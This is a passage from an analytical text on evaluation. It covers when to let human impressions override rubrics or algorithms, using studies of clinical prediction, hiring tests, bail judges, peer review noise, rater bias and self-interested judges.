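A weight of 0 means keeping the rubric's score, with error *V*. A weight of 1 is a full override, which replaces *V* with *b*² + *S*. Adding the whole impression therefore helps only if *b*² + *S* is less than *V*. To find the best weight, we set the derivative with respect to *w* to zero:

$$w = \frac{V}{V+S+b^2}.$$

Suppose *V* is 4 and *b*² + *S* is 5. The best weight is 4/9, and the errors at various weights are as follows.

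| Weight on the impression | Error left from the rubric | Error added by the evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 4/9 | 1.23 | 0.99 | 2.22 |
| 4/5 | 0.16 | 3.20 | 3.36 |
| 8/9 | 0.05 | 3.95 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The evaluator has the same information in every row. It nearly halves the error at the best weight but raises it from 4 to 5 when used in full. An evaluator who thinks that *b*² + *S* is only 1 will choose a weight of 4/5 and get about a third of the possible reduction in error. Any weight above 8/9, which is twice the best one, gives a larger error than ignoring the impression, so overconfidence alone can make the decision worse even when the evaluator has useful information.

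It also matters how the 5 divides into bias and noise. If *b* is 2 and *S* is 1, an organiser who discovers the bias can subtract it, and the best achievable error falls to 0.8. If *b* is 1 and *S* is 4, the same correction only gets the error down to 2. (Evaluators who lean on purpose, for gain, may lean further once they expect the correction.)

Most decisions are yes or no, so giving an impression partial weight means overriding the score only when the impression is strong. The dissenting essay averages 7 on the history society's sheet and its rival averages 8. A judge who would not adjust the rival's score, and who gives impressions full weight, will reverse the result if the dissenting essay seems to deserve more than one extra point. At a weight of 4/9, it has to seem to deserve more than 2.25 extra points.

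This caution can leave the wrong essay in first place. The dissenting essay deserves a 9, but a judge who correctly senses that its score is two points too low will raise it only to 7.9, and the rival still wins. The best weight minimises the average error over many entries but will get some of them wrong.

### The broken leg

An evaluator's impressions vary in reliability, but a single weight treats them all as equally reliable. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of an impression that deserves nearly full weight. A formula predicts that somebody will go to the cinema, but a clinician knows that the person has just broken a leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. According to the encyclopaedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, the fracture is an objective fact that people can establish very accurately, and it correlates highly with staying at home. In the model,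 *b* and *S* are close to zero and *e* is large, so the best weight is close to 1.

Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg, so they can rarely, if ever, justify disregarding a valid formula. The parish registers in the dissenting essay come fairly close to that standard, because a judge can check whether the census boundary moved. If it did, the sheet's fourth line rests on a false premise. A judge who feels that an essay has unusual depth may be right, but has nothing comparable to check.

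Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, someone weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction, also called mechanical or actuarial, a fixed rule combines it. The few studies available in 1954 mostly favoured the rule. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly come out the same way. Of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

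That count comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis in which Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially outperformed them in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The typical gap is therefore modest, but it nearly always favours the mechanical method, and a formula costs much less than a clinician.

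These studies compare a person with a formula, rather than a formula with and without a person's corrections. The evaluator in the table has a larger error than the formula, 5 against 4, but can still cut the formula's error to 2.22. Someone who is less accurate than a formula may still be able to improve it, and researchers have to examine the overrides to find out.

### A formula fitted to the judge

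Lewis Goldberg of the Oregon Research Institute found a way to estimate how much judges lose through inconsistency. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), he used judgements that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had read 861 patients' results on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics and had already been diagnosed.

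For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula to predict the psychologist's ratings from the 11 questionnaire scales, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The formulas did better on average in five of the seven groups of patients, and Goldberg reports that the advantage persisted when he fitted the formulas to a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

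It seems odd that a copy should outperform the original. Goldberg's explanation is that people have off days. A tired or distracted psychologist will rate the same profile differently on two occasions, while the formula always gives it the same score. The formula also loses something, namely any valid insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum. The net result depends on an equation for the judge's accuracy:

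$$r = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here *R*ₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear formula for predicting them, and *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them. *G* is the correlation between the scores from those two formulas. *C* is the correlation between the part of the diagnoses and the part of the ratings that their formulas don't explain, so it measures insight beyond the weighted sum. The accuracy of the judge's formula is *GR*ₑ.

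For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 gives 0.24, so departures from the formula lower the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07. Insight adds 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. The psychologists saw something that their formulas missed, but it added slightly less accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

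Averaging also removes inconsistency. The average rating of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, better than the typical formula, while a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so replacing the panel with a formula mainly discarded the psychologists' insight.

A crude formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44, higher than the best psychologist's 0.39, which suggests that the formulas didn't need to distil expert wisdom to work. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights are superior to real judges, though the models he discusses code each predictor so that it points in the right direction. The expert's main contribution may be choosing the predictors and knowing which way they point, and applying them consistently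 takes no expertise.

Goldberg similarly concluded that, for tasks with known outcomes, people should look for new predictors and better ways of combining them, and leave the individual predictions to a formula.

### Managers who overrule a job test

The psychologists had no formula to override. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) provides evidence on actual overrides from 15 firms that introduced a job test. The firms hired people for one kind of low-skilled service job, which the researchers can't name but compare to data entry or call centre work. The test was an online questionnaire, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Managers saw the ratings and could ignore them.

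Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median worker stayed for only 99 days and spent several weeks of that in training the firms paid for. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Using a full set of controls, they found that the test lengthened job tenure by just over 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

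The researchers then looked at 91,000 hires made by 445 managers after the test was introduced. They counted an exception for every pair in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that applicant pool. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Four greens remain unhired, so there are four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have produced 2 × 8 = 16 exceptions, the most possible, so the exception rate is 4/16, or 25%. The average in the study was 22%.

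Managers who know a lot about the applicants will overrule a hiring test often, but so will managers who favour the wrong people or misread interviews. Only the well-informed managers should end up with better hires. If knowledge were the only reason for overruling the test, managers who did it more often would have workers who stayed longer.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. With full controls, each additional standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6% shorter tenure. The test also lengthened tenure less in locations where managers made many exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. They can't separate bias from mistakes, and the kind of overconfidence shown in the table would count as a mistake.

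The firms didn't assign exception rates at random, and the data don't include job offers. If a manager hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down, that would appear to be an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant had declined.

The researchers also compared applicants whom a manager first passed over, but who started work in a later month, with the workers hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but this estimate is too noisy to rely on. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. The comparison is limited because it includes only passed-over applicants who were eventually hired, and they may have been better than those who never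 were.

The slope across managers is evidence mainly against frequent overruling, which we would expect to do harm if managers gave weak impressions too much weight. It doesn't show that every exception did harm. A manager who makes few exceptions might reserve them for something like a broken leg, and those exceptions might help.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail until their case ends. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 of these judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and prior arrests, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended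 detaining.

Misconduct in this study means failing to appear in court or getting arrested again before the case ends. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, since a simple comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who may release riskier people because they dislike jailing anyone. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. With release rates matched, the two misconduct rates differ only if the judge and the algorithm rank defendants differently.

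Comparing the judges with the algorithm is difficult because some of the people it would have released were in jail, where they could not miss a court date. Nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The raw data are compatible with 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm, if all the detained defendants would have behaved well, or with none doing worse, if all would have misbehaved.

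Angelova and colleagues narrowed this down using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw comparable defendants. They took everyone with a risk score at or below some cutoff and recorded the share of that group each judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. The height of the line there estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released the entire group. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives an estimate for every release rate.

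Suppose judges who release 80% of a low-risk group see 12% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives 14% misconduct. The estimate assumes that the trend continues, which is a fairly small assumption for low-risk groups because some judges already release nearly everyone in them. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

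Angelova and colleagues' main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of 6 points, while the other 10% did better. The 2025 journal version gives the same figure. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This claim is much less secure than the finding that the judges failed to match the algorithm, since its standard error is 14 points. Among defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the extended line gives 14.7% for all defendants. With 83% released, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges were jailing the safer people. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point,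 and if it is too low by that much, the figure for the detained rises to about 15%, close to that of the people released.

### What the successful judges do differently

The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. Experience, politics and a law degree didn't predict success, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the successful group.

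Successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores, and put similar weight on the facts it used. Following Goldberg's idea, the researchers trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from those facts alone. The less successful judges did worse than the algorithm imitating them, as the typical psychologist did, while the successful judges did better. Whatever the successful judges added beyond the standard facts was therefore more insight than noise.

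The less successful judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient towards defendants with aggravating factors, such as being a threat to others, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 judges, the successful ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

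The less successful judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rates for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the successful judges' rates hardly changed. The effect disappeared within a few shifts, and the extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct among those still released. In the model, such a reaction adds to *S* without improving the information about *e*.

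A judge counted as successful if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This is a low bar, so the group probably includes some judges who did do worse. The group as a whole still reduced misconduct by about 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best 10%, which makes it hard to set a rule for who may override.

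Some judges may also have succeeded by changing defendants' behaviour rather than predicting it. The successful judges relied less on cash bail and were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these measures work, a judge can achieve a lower misconduct rate than the algorithm without being better at identifying risky defendants.

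A recommendation may also affect decisions in ways unrelated to the information it contains. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. These results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For instance, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the algorithm advised release. If so, the weight judges give their own impressions depends partly on who will be blamed, which is unrelated to *V*, *b* or *S*.

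### Outcomes narrower than the aim

The main objection to the hiring and bail studies is that they measure only part of what managers and judges are trying to achieve. A firm wants workers who stay, but it also wants them to be productive and honest. A court wants defendants to turn up, but a judge may also care that a defendant is the only carer for a small child. If managers and judges accept shorter tenure or worse conduct on bail to serve such aims, the studies count their good-faith overrides as mistakes. This favours the algorithm, because its designers built it to predict the outcome the researchers measured.

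Both research teams looked for signs of such trade-offs. Hoffman and colleagues had data on hourly output for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. If managers were sacrificing tenure for productivity, those who made more exceptions should have hired faster workers. Instead, their workers were very slightly slower, and the margin of error rules out anything more than a tiny gain in speed. This resolves the objection for productivity, but managers could still have been sacrificing tenure for honesty or to give someone a chance.

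For bail, the reply is stronger, because the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released the carer out of sympathy would be departing from that aim. Angelova and colleagues also reran the analysis with misconduct weighted by its cost to society, in case judges cared mainly about serious crimes, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and severity of charge, the share doing worse never fell below 74%. The less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either, because judges who did better than the algorithm on one tended to do better on the other.

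The researchers acknowledge that this reply depends on bail decisions having a narrow aim. Judges at sentencing and college admissions officers may legitimately pursue several aims at once, and an algorithm that predicts one of them is a poor standard for the rest. The bail judges also had little chance to learn anything special about a defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. An examiner who spends an hour with an essay has a better chance of noticing something the rubric doesn't cover.

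There is some evidence that expert judgement adds more in skilled and complex work. Hoffman and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to such jobs, where a manager's private knowledge may be more valuable. They cite research in which reviewers of scientific proposals provided useful information about quality that CVs and other metrics lacked. The results in medicine are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from the guidelines for a heart condition had no measurable justification, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

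Many subjective criteria lack even a narrow outcome. The history society will never learn how many points its sheet misses, so it can't calculate the best weight for its judges' impressions. Goldberg proposed his fitted formulas for this situation, since they require the judge's past ratings but no outcome data. But the relevant features must also be recorded as numbers, and nobody has done that for whether an essay overturns the question.

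If two judges proposed corrections independently, the society could estimate *S* but not *b*, since both judges may overrate essays that prove everyone wrong. Judges who never learn how their choices turned out also have little chance to discover that they trust their impressions too much.

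## Noise and unintended bias in human scoring

When two judges independently give the same essay different scores, the difference shows that there is noise but not what causes it, and different kinds of noise need different remedies. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book on unwanted variation in professional judgement, distinguishes three kinds. Level noise comes from differences in severity, with some judges scoring everything lower than others do. Pattern noise comes from differences in how judges respond to particular works, after allowing for severity. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might score the same work differently on another day.

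### Three judges and three essays

Suppose three of the history society's judges give overall scores to the dissenting essay, its rival and a weaker third entry.

| | Dissenting essay | Rival | Third essay | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Judge 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Judge 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Essay's average | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Each essay's scores have a variance of 2 around their average, so the total noise is 2. The judges' averages are 7, 6 and 5, and the overall average is 6. The variance of the judges' averages is 2/3, or about 0.67, which is the level noise.

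To find the pattern noise, we predict each score from the essay's average and the judge's severity. Judge 1 is a point more generous than average, so we expect an 8 for the dissenting essay. The actual score is 6, a difference of −2. Judge 1's differences for the three essays are −2, +1 and +1, Judge 2's are +2, −1 and −1, and Judge 3's are all zero. The squares of these differences add up to 12, and dividing by the nine scores gives a pattern noise of 1.33. Level noise and pattern noise add up to the total of 2.

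Judge 3 is the harshest of the three, but this doesn't affect the ranking because every entry loses the same amount. Harshness matters when different entries go to different judges, as exam scripts often do. If only Judge 3 read the dissenting essay and only Judge 1 read the third essay, they would score 6 and 5, although their averages are four points apart. An organiser can correct for this by adding a point to Judge 3's scores and subtracting one from Judge 1's. But this works only if the judges normally see comparable entries, since a judge who gets a strong batch will look generous.

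Adjusting for severity does not remove pattern noise. Judge 1 scores the rival essay four points above the dissenting one, while Judge 2 scores the dissenting essay two points higher, so the winner may depend on which judge is on the panel.

The table can't show occasion noise because each judge read each essay only once. Judge 1's 6 for the dissenting essay could reflect a settled opinion or a bad morning. Suppose the judges score everything again a month later, having forgotten their first scores, and three of the nine scores move by one point. The average squared change is 3/9, or 0.33. Both readings contribute equally to that change, so the occasion noise in a single reading has a variance of about 0.17, which is small compared with 2.

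Kahneman and colleagues tentatively suggest that occasion noise is often a small share of total noise and that stable pattern noise is usually larger than level noise. Their examples of occasion noise include a study of 682 real college admissions decisions, in which officers gave more weight to academic strengths on cloudy days.

### Noise audits

In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases without consulting each other. Kahneman and colleagues ran one at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same five invented customers. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average, as if one had quoted $7,250 and the other $12,750. That was about five times what most of the underwriters and executives had expected. The company loses customers when a premium is too high and money when it is too low, so such errors don't cancel out.

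The book also describes an early study in which 208 criminal judges recommended sentences for 16 invented cases. The judges all agreed on whether to imprison the defendant in only three of the cases. In one case the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15. With so many judges, the most extreme answer is a poor guide to how much two typical judges would differ. But because they all read the same cases, differences between defendants can't explain the spread, though they might in court records.

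Teachers can disagree widely even when scoring simple schoolwork. Zhang, Heffernan and Lan, in *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, studied teachers who scored written maths answers from 0 to 4 on an online platform. One question asked whether a girl called Jessie was right that $9 is 0.75 of $12. She was right, but one teacher gave no points to an answer that said she was wrong, while another gave full marks to an answer that made the same mistake. For the 523 responses that more than one teacher scored, kappa was only 0.083. These responses are a small part of the data, and the average score on the platform was above 3, which makes chance agreement high and tends to lower kappa.

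Zhang and colleagues also trained programs to predict the teachers' scores. A program that treated all teachers alike reached a kappa of 0.617. Allowing for each teacher's general tendencies raised kappa to 0.628, and letting those tendencies depend on the question and answer raised it to 0.641. The gains are small, but they suggest that the teachers differed in how they reacted to particular answers as well as in how severely they scored.

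### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested the consistency of its peer review, which relies partly on subjective criteria such as originality and significance. In 2014, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 organisers ran a larger version without telling the reviewers, and the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

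These percentages make the process look more consistent than it was, because some of the agreement comes from chance. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.34. The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of these cases the other committee rejected the paper. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been rejected by a different committee, compared with 77% if the decisions had been random. The 23% disagreement rate also treats 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the disagreement rate was 27%.

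The two committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This should worry the history society, since a prize is even more selective.

Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in the 2014 review scores into three parts. The submitted paper accounted for 1.28, the reviewer's severity (level noise) for 0.24, and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper for 1.27. That last part combines pattern noise and occasion noise, and is about five times as large as the level noise.

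The reviewers may have disagreed even more than these figures suggest. If three independent reviewers assess each paper and we correct their scores for severity, the averages from two committees should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare it with a prediction of 0.50, but that is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. With three independent reviewers, a correlation of 0.55 implies that the paper accounts for only about 29% of the variance in one reviewer's corrected score, rather than half. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other during discussion, so their scores showed more agreement than they originally had.

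### A brother's name

Unlike noise, which disadvantages people at random, bias repeatedly disadvantages the same people. Scorers can be biased without wishing to favour anyone, whereas conflict-of-interest rules target deliberate favouritism. For *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, Quinn (2020) asked 1,549 American teachers to rate a short handwritten piece about a second-grade boy's weekend. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was either Dashawn, to suggest a Black author, or Connor, to suggest a white one.

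Teachers first used a seven-level scale that ran from far below to far above grade level, with no definitions of the levels. According to Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn's account of the experiment, about 35% rated the Connor version at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version. The teachers then used a four-level rubric to rate how well the author recounted an event. For each version, about 37% of ratings were in the top two levels. Teachers' measured racial attitudes didn't predict how biased their ratings were.

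With about 775 teachers per version, a simple calculation gives each comparison a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. The true gap on the vague scale could therefore be close to zero or twice as large as measured, and a modest gap might have remained under the rubric without the experiment detecting it. Quinn reports that the results held up under other ways of analysing the ratings.

It is also hard to tell which feature of the rubric helped, because everyone used it second, it had fewer levels, and it covered one narrow quality instead of the writing as a whole. The experiment does not show how teachers would use it with pupils they know. I find it plausible that clear criteria leave less room for stereotypes, but the evidence here is one experiment with a small effect.

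### Umpires and cameras

Clear criteria may not be enough if nobody checks how people apply them. In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch pass, the umpire decides whether it went through the strike zone, an area defined by home plate and the batter's body. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which helps the pitcher; otherwise it is a ball. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) examined major league pitches from 2004 to 2008, when some ballparks had QuesTec, a camera system the league used to evaluate umpires.

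*Caught Looking*, a review by the economist Michael Wenz for Baseball Prospectus, summarises research that found that umpires in parks without QuesTec cameras were 0.59 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the pitcher was of their own race or ethnicity. The cameras reduced this difference by 1.07 points, turning the advantage into a slight disadvantage. The apparent bias also disappeared when many people were watching, such as at well-attended games. It affected less than one pitch per team per game on average, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect when they combined monitored and unmonitored situations.

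Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012), in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, tested the finding on data from 1997 to 2008. They also found an advantage for pitchers who matched the umpire at first, but it disappeared when they controlled for each pitcher's usual rate of called strikes, probably because the pitchers who matched their umpires most often also tended to throw more strikes.

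The effect of monitoring depends on a similar choice. It is significant if the analysis gives each pitcher two usual rates, one for parks with QuesTec and one for parks without, but not if it gives each pitcher only one. Wenz thinks either choice is defensible, because players and umpires may have adapted to the cameras in different ways.

Millions of pitches also contain less information about race than we might expect. Tainsky and colleagues count only about 2,550 pitches from 2004 to 2008 in which a Black umpire judged a Black pitcher. Even if we treat those pitches as independent, their called-strike rate has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, three times the reported bias. Wenz also describes a study by Jeff Hamrick and John Rasp of more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010, which found no significant evidence that monitoring changed how umpires treated players of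 different races.

The evidence for racial bias among umpires is therefore weak, and any bias is probably small. There is better evidence that monitoring changed how umpires called pitches or how pitchers threw them. Wenz reports that called strikes were more common in parks monitored by QuesTec in all three studies.

### Halo and order effects

A judge's errors on one score sheet are often correlated. The halo effect occurs when an impression of one quality influences the scores for others, as when an elegant opening paragraph earns an essay extra points for evidence. If the scores on four criteria each have a noise variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.25 when the errors are independent, but 1 when a single general impression moves all four scores together. In the second case, the four scores give the organisers little more information than a single overall score would. Judges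 can reduce the problem by scoring every entry on one criterion before starting the next.

Order matters too, since an ordinary essay may look worse after a brilliant one. The less successful bail judges reacted similarly, becoming harsher after seeing a defendant rearrested for a violent crime. Language models used as judges can also be sensitive to order. If all nine judges read the essays in the same order, they may all make the same mistake. Giving each judge a different order makes the mistakes vary, so they partly cancel out in the average.

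### What a larger panel can and cannot fix

As with the nine judges of the essay prize, averaging independent scores leaves the squared bias *b*² unchanged and divides the noise variance *σ*² by the number of judges, *n*. But if any two judges' noise has a correlation of *ρ*, because they talked before scoring or read the entries in the same order, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

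Suppose the shared bias is one point and the noise variance is 2, as in the table of three judges.

| Number of judges | Error with independent noise | Error with a correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.52 |

The first few extra judges help most, and after that the panel mainly averages the same mistakes. Nine independent judges do better than a hundred whose noise is correlated, so there is good reason to collect scores before anyone discusses them. Discussion may not add much consistency. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews and 0.586 at the end.

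A larger panel can make the effect of a prejudice more consistent. Suppose a third of potential judges take 1.5 points off any essay by an outsider. A panel of three could include anywhere from none to three of these judges, but a very large panel will take off about half a point almost every time. In exploratory results, Education Next reports a gap of about 8 percentage points among white teachers and no evidence of one among teachers of colour, so a panel's bias may depend on who is on it.

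Some biases are so common that replacing the members of a scoring panel would probably not remove them. *Umpire home bias in Major League Baseball* (2024) reports that umpires made more mistakes in favour of home batters between 2010 and 2019, and that characteristics of the umpires, players and stadiums didn't fully explain this. If several umpires voted on every pitch, they would probably still favour the home team.

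Averaging can also hide something that only one judge noticed. Suppose two reviewers give a paper an 8, and a third gives it a 2 after finding that its main proof is false. The average is 6, which NeurIPS defines as marginally above its acceptance threshold. The organisers should check the proof instead of adding reviewers who might miss the same error.

More consistent scores may not be more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the review scores of the accepted 2014 papers and their later citations. For the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper eventually had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers makes a correlation harder to find. But these results offer little evidence that more consistent scores would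 have identified the most influential papers.

### The cost of a narrower rubric

If averaging the scores doesn't remove a shared prejudice, the society could try to reduce its effect by making the criteria more specific. In Quinn's experiment, the rubric covered only how well the boy recounted an event. A teacher who followed it could not mark him down for a vague impression of weakness, but also could not reward him for being funny. In the essay prize, a more specific version of "answers the question" would make it harder for judges to favour people they find congenial, but the dissenting essay would still score low on it.

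Whether a vague or a specific rubric produces less error depends on how common the two problems are. Suppose 20 of 100 entries come from outsiders, and judges using vague criteria score each of them one point too low. The total squared error is 20. Suppose also that specific criteria remove this prejudice but cause entries that do something the rubric's writers did not foresee to score three points too low. With five such entries, the total is 45 and the vague rubric is better. With two, it is 18 and the specific rubric is slightly better.

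Prejudice hurts the same people every year, which is a reason to prefer the specific rubric that squared error doesn't capture. But a fixed rubric may also repeatedly disadvantage unconventional work. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if errors are inevitable, inconsistent ones may be preferable because they keep the process from always rejecting the same type of paper. They recommend scoring qualities such as rigour and originality separately and combining the scores in a way the committee agrees on, but warn against removing the subjective element.

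Removing the writers' names from the essays would reduce some prejudice without narrowing the criteria. But other clues would remain, since the teachers in Quinn's experiment inferred the boy's race from a name in his story.

### Disagreement that is not noise

Defenders of human panels can reply that much of this variation isn't error. Reviewers may disagree about whether a surprising idea matters more than a thorough experiment. Kahneman and colleagues accept that variety is welcome in matters of taste, such as film reviews. If a prize is partly a matter of taste, an audit that counts every difference as noise will exaggerate the problem.

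The 2021 NeurIPS organisers studied papers on which two committees had disagreed by showing senior reviewers the other committee's reviews and discussion. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Their comments described genuine disputes about the value of a contribution and cases where one committee had missed a flaw, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work.

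We can't tell from the survey how common each situation was. Beygelzimer and colleagues received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers, and from both committees on only 18. They also note that people may stand by a decision because opinions are hard to change once formed.

In a better study, researchers would first ask judges how much they value originality, evidence and other qualities. The judges would then score a set of essays, reading some of them twice, and some of the repeated essays would carry a different author's name the second time. Score changes when the name stayed the same would reveal occasion noise, and any consistent effect of changing the name would reveal bias. Researchers could then test whether the judges' stated values predict how their scores differ on new essays. If judges who say they value originality reliably give original essays more points than their colleagues do,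 the disagreement is at least partly about values.

The researchers would also need to show the judges any evidence the judges had overlooked. In the table, Judge 1 gives the dissenting essay a 6 and Judge 2 gives it a 9. If Judge 1 raises the score after a colleague points out the parish registers, the original 6 was partly a mistake. But Judge 1 may understand the registers and still believe that entrants should accept the question as set. In that case, much of the pattern noise we calculated comes from a dispute about what the prize is for. Adding judges would not settle it, because the result would depend on how many judges of each opinion the society invited.

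## Dishonest and self-interested evaluators

Judges can honestly disagree about what a prize is for, so a bribed judge can pass for a sincere dissenter. In the table of three judges, one gave the dissenting essay a 6 and another gave it a 9. The scores would be the same if the author of the rival essay had paid for the 6.

### How evaluators abuse discretion

The simplest abuse is for a judge to inflate a favourite's score. On a panel of nine, a judge who adds three points to one entry raises its average by a third of a point. If the judge also takes three points off the closest rival, the gap between the two shifts by two thirds of a point. On a panel of three, the same changes would shift the gap by two points, enough to overturn a one-point lead.

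Judges can also trade votes. Suppose two judges sit on the panels for both the essay prize and the society's poetry prize, and one cares more about the essay prize while the other cares more about the poetry prize. Each votes as the other wishes in the contest they care less about. A rule against scoring your own friends doesn't prevent this, because each judge gives the dishonest score to a stranger.

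Selling scores for money works the same way, except that the buyer doesn't have to be a judge. Other evaluators have no favourite at all and choose whichever score is least likely to get them into trouble with voters or an employer. Capture, meaning control or influence over an evaluator by someone who gains from the result, often needs no explicit deal. If a sports federation picks the judges, they know what it wants without being told. (Someone who can influence the design of an automated scorer may not need to approach any judge.)

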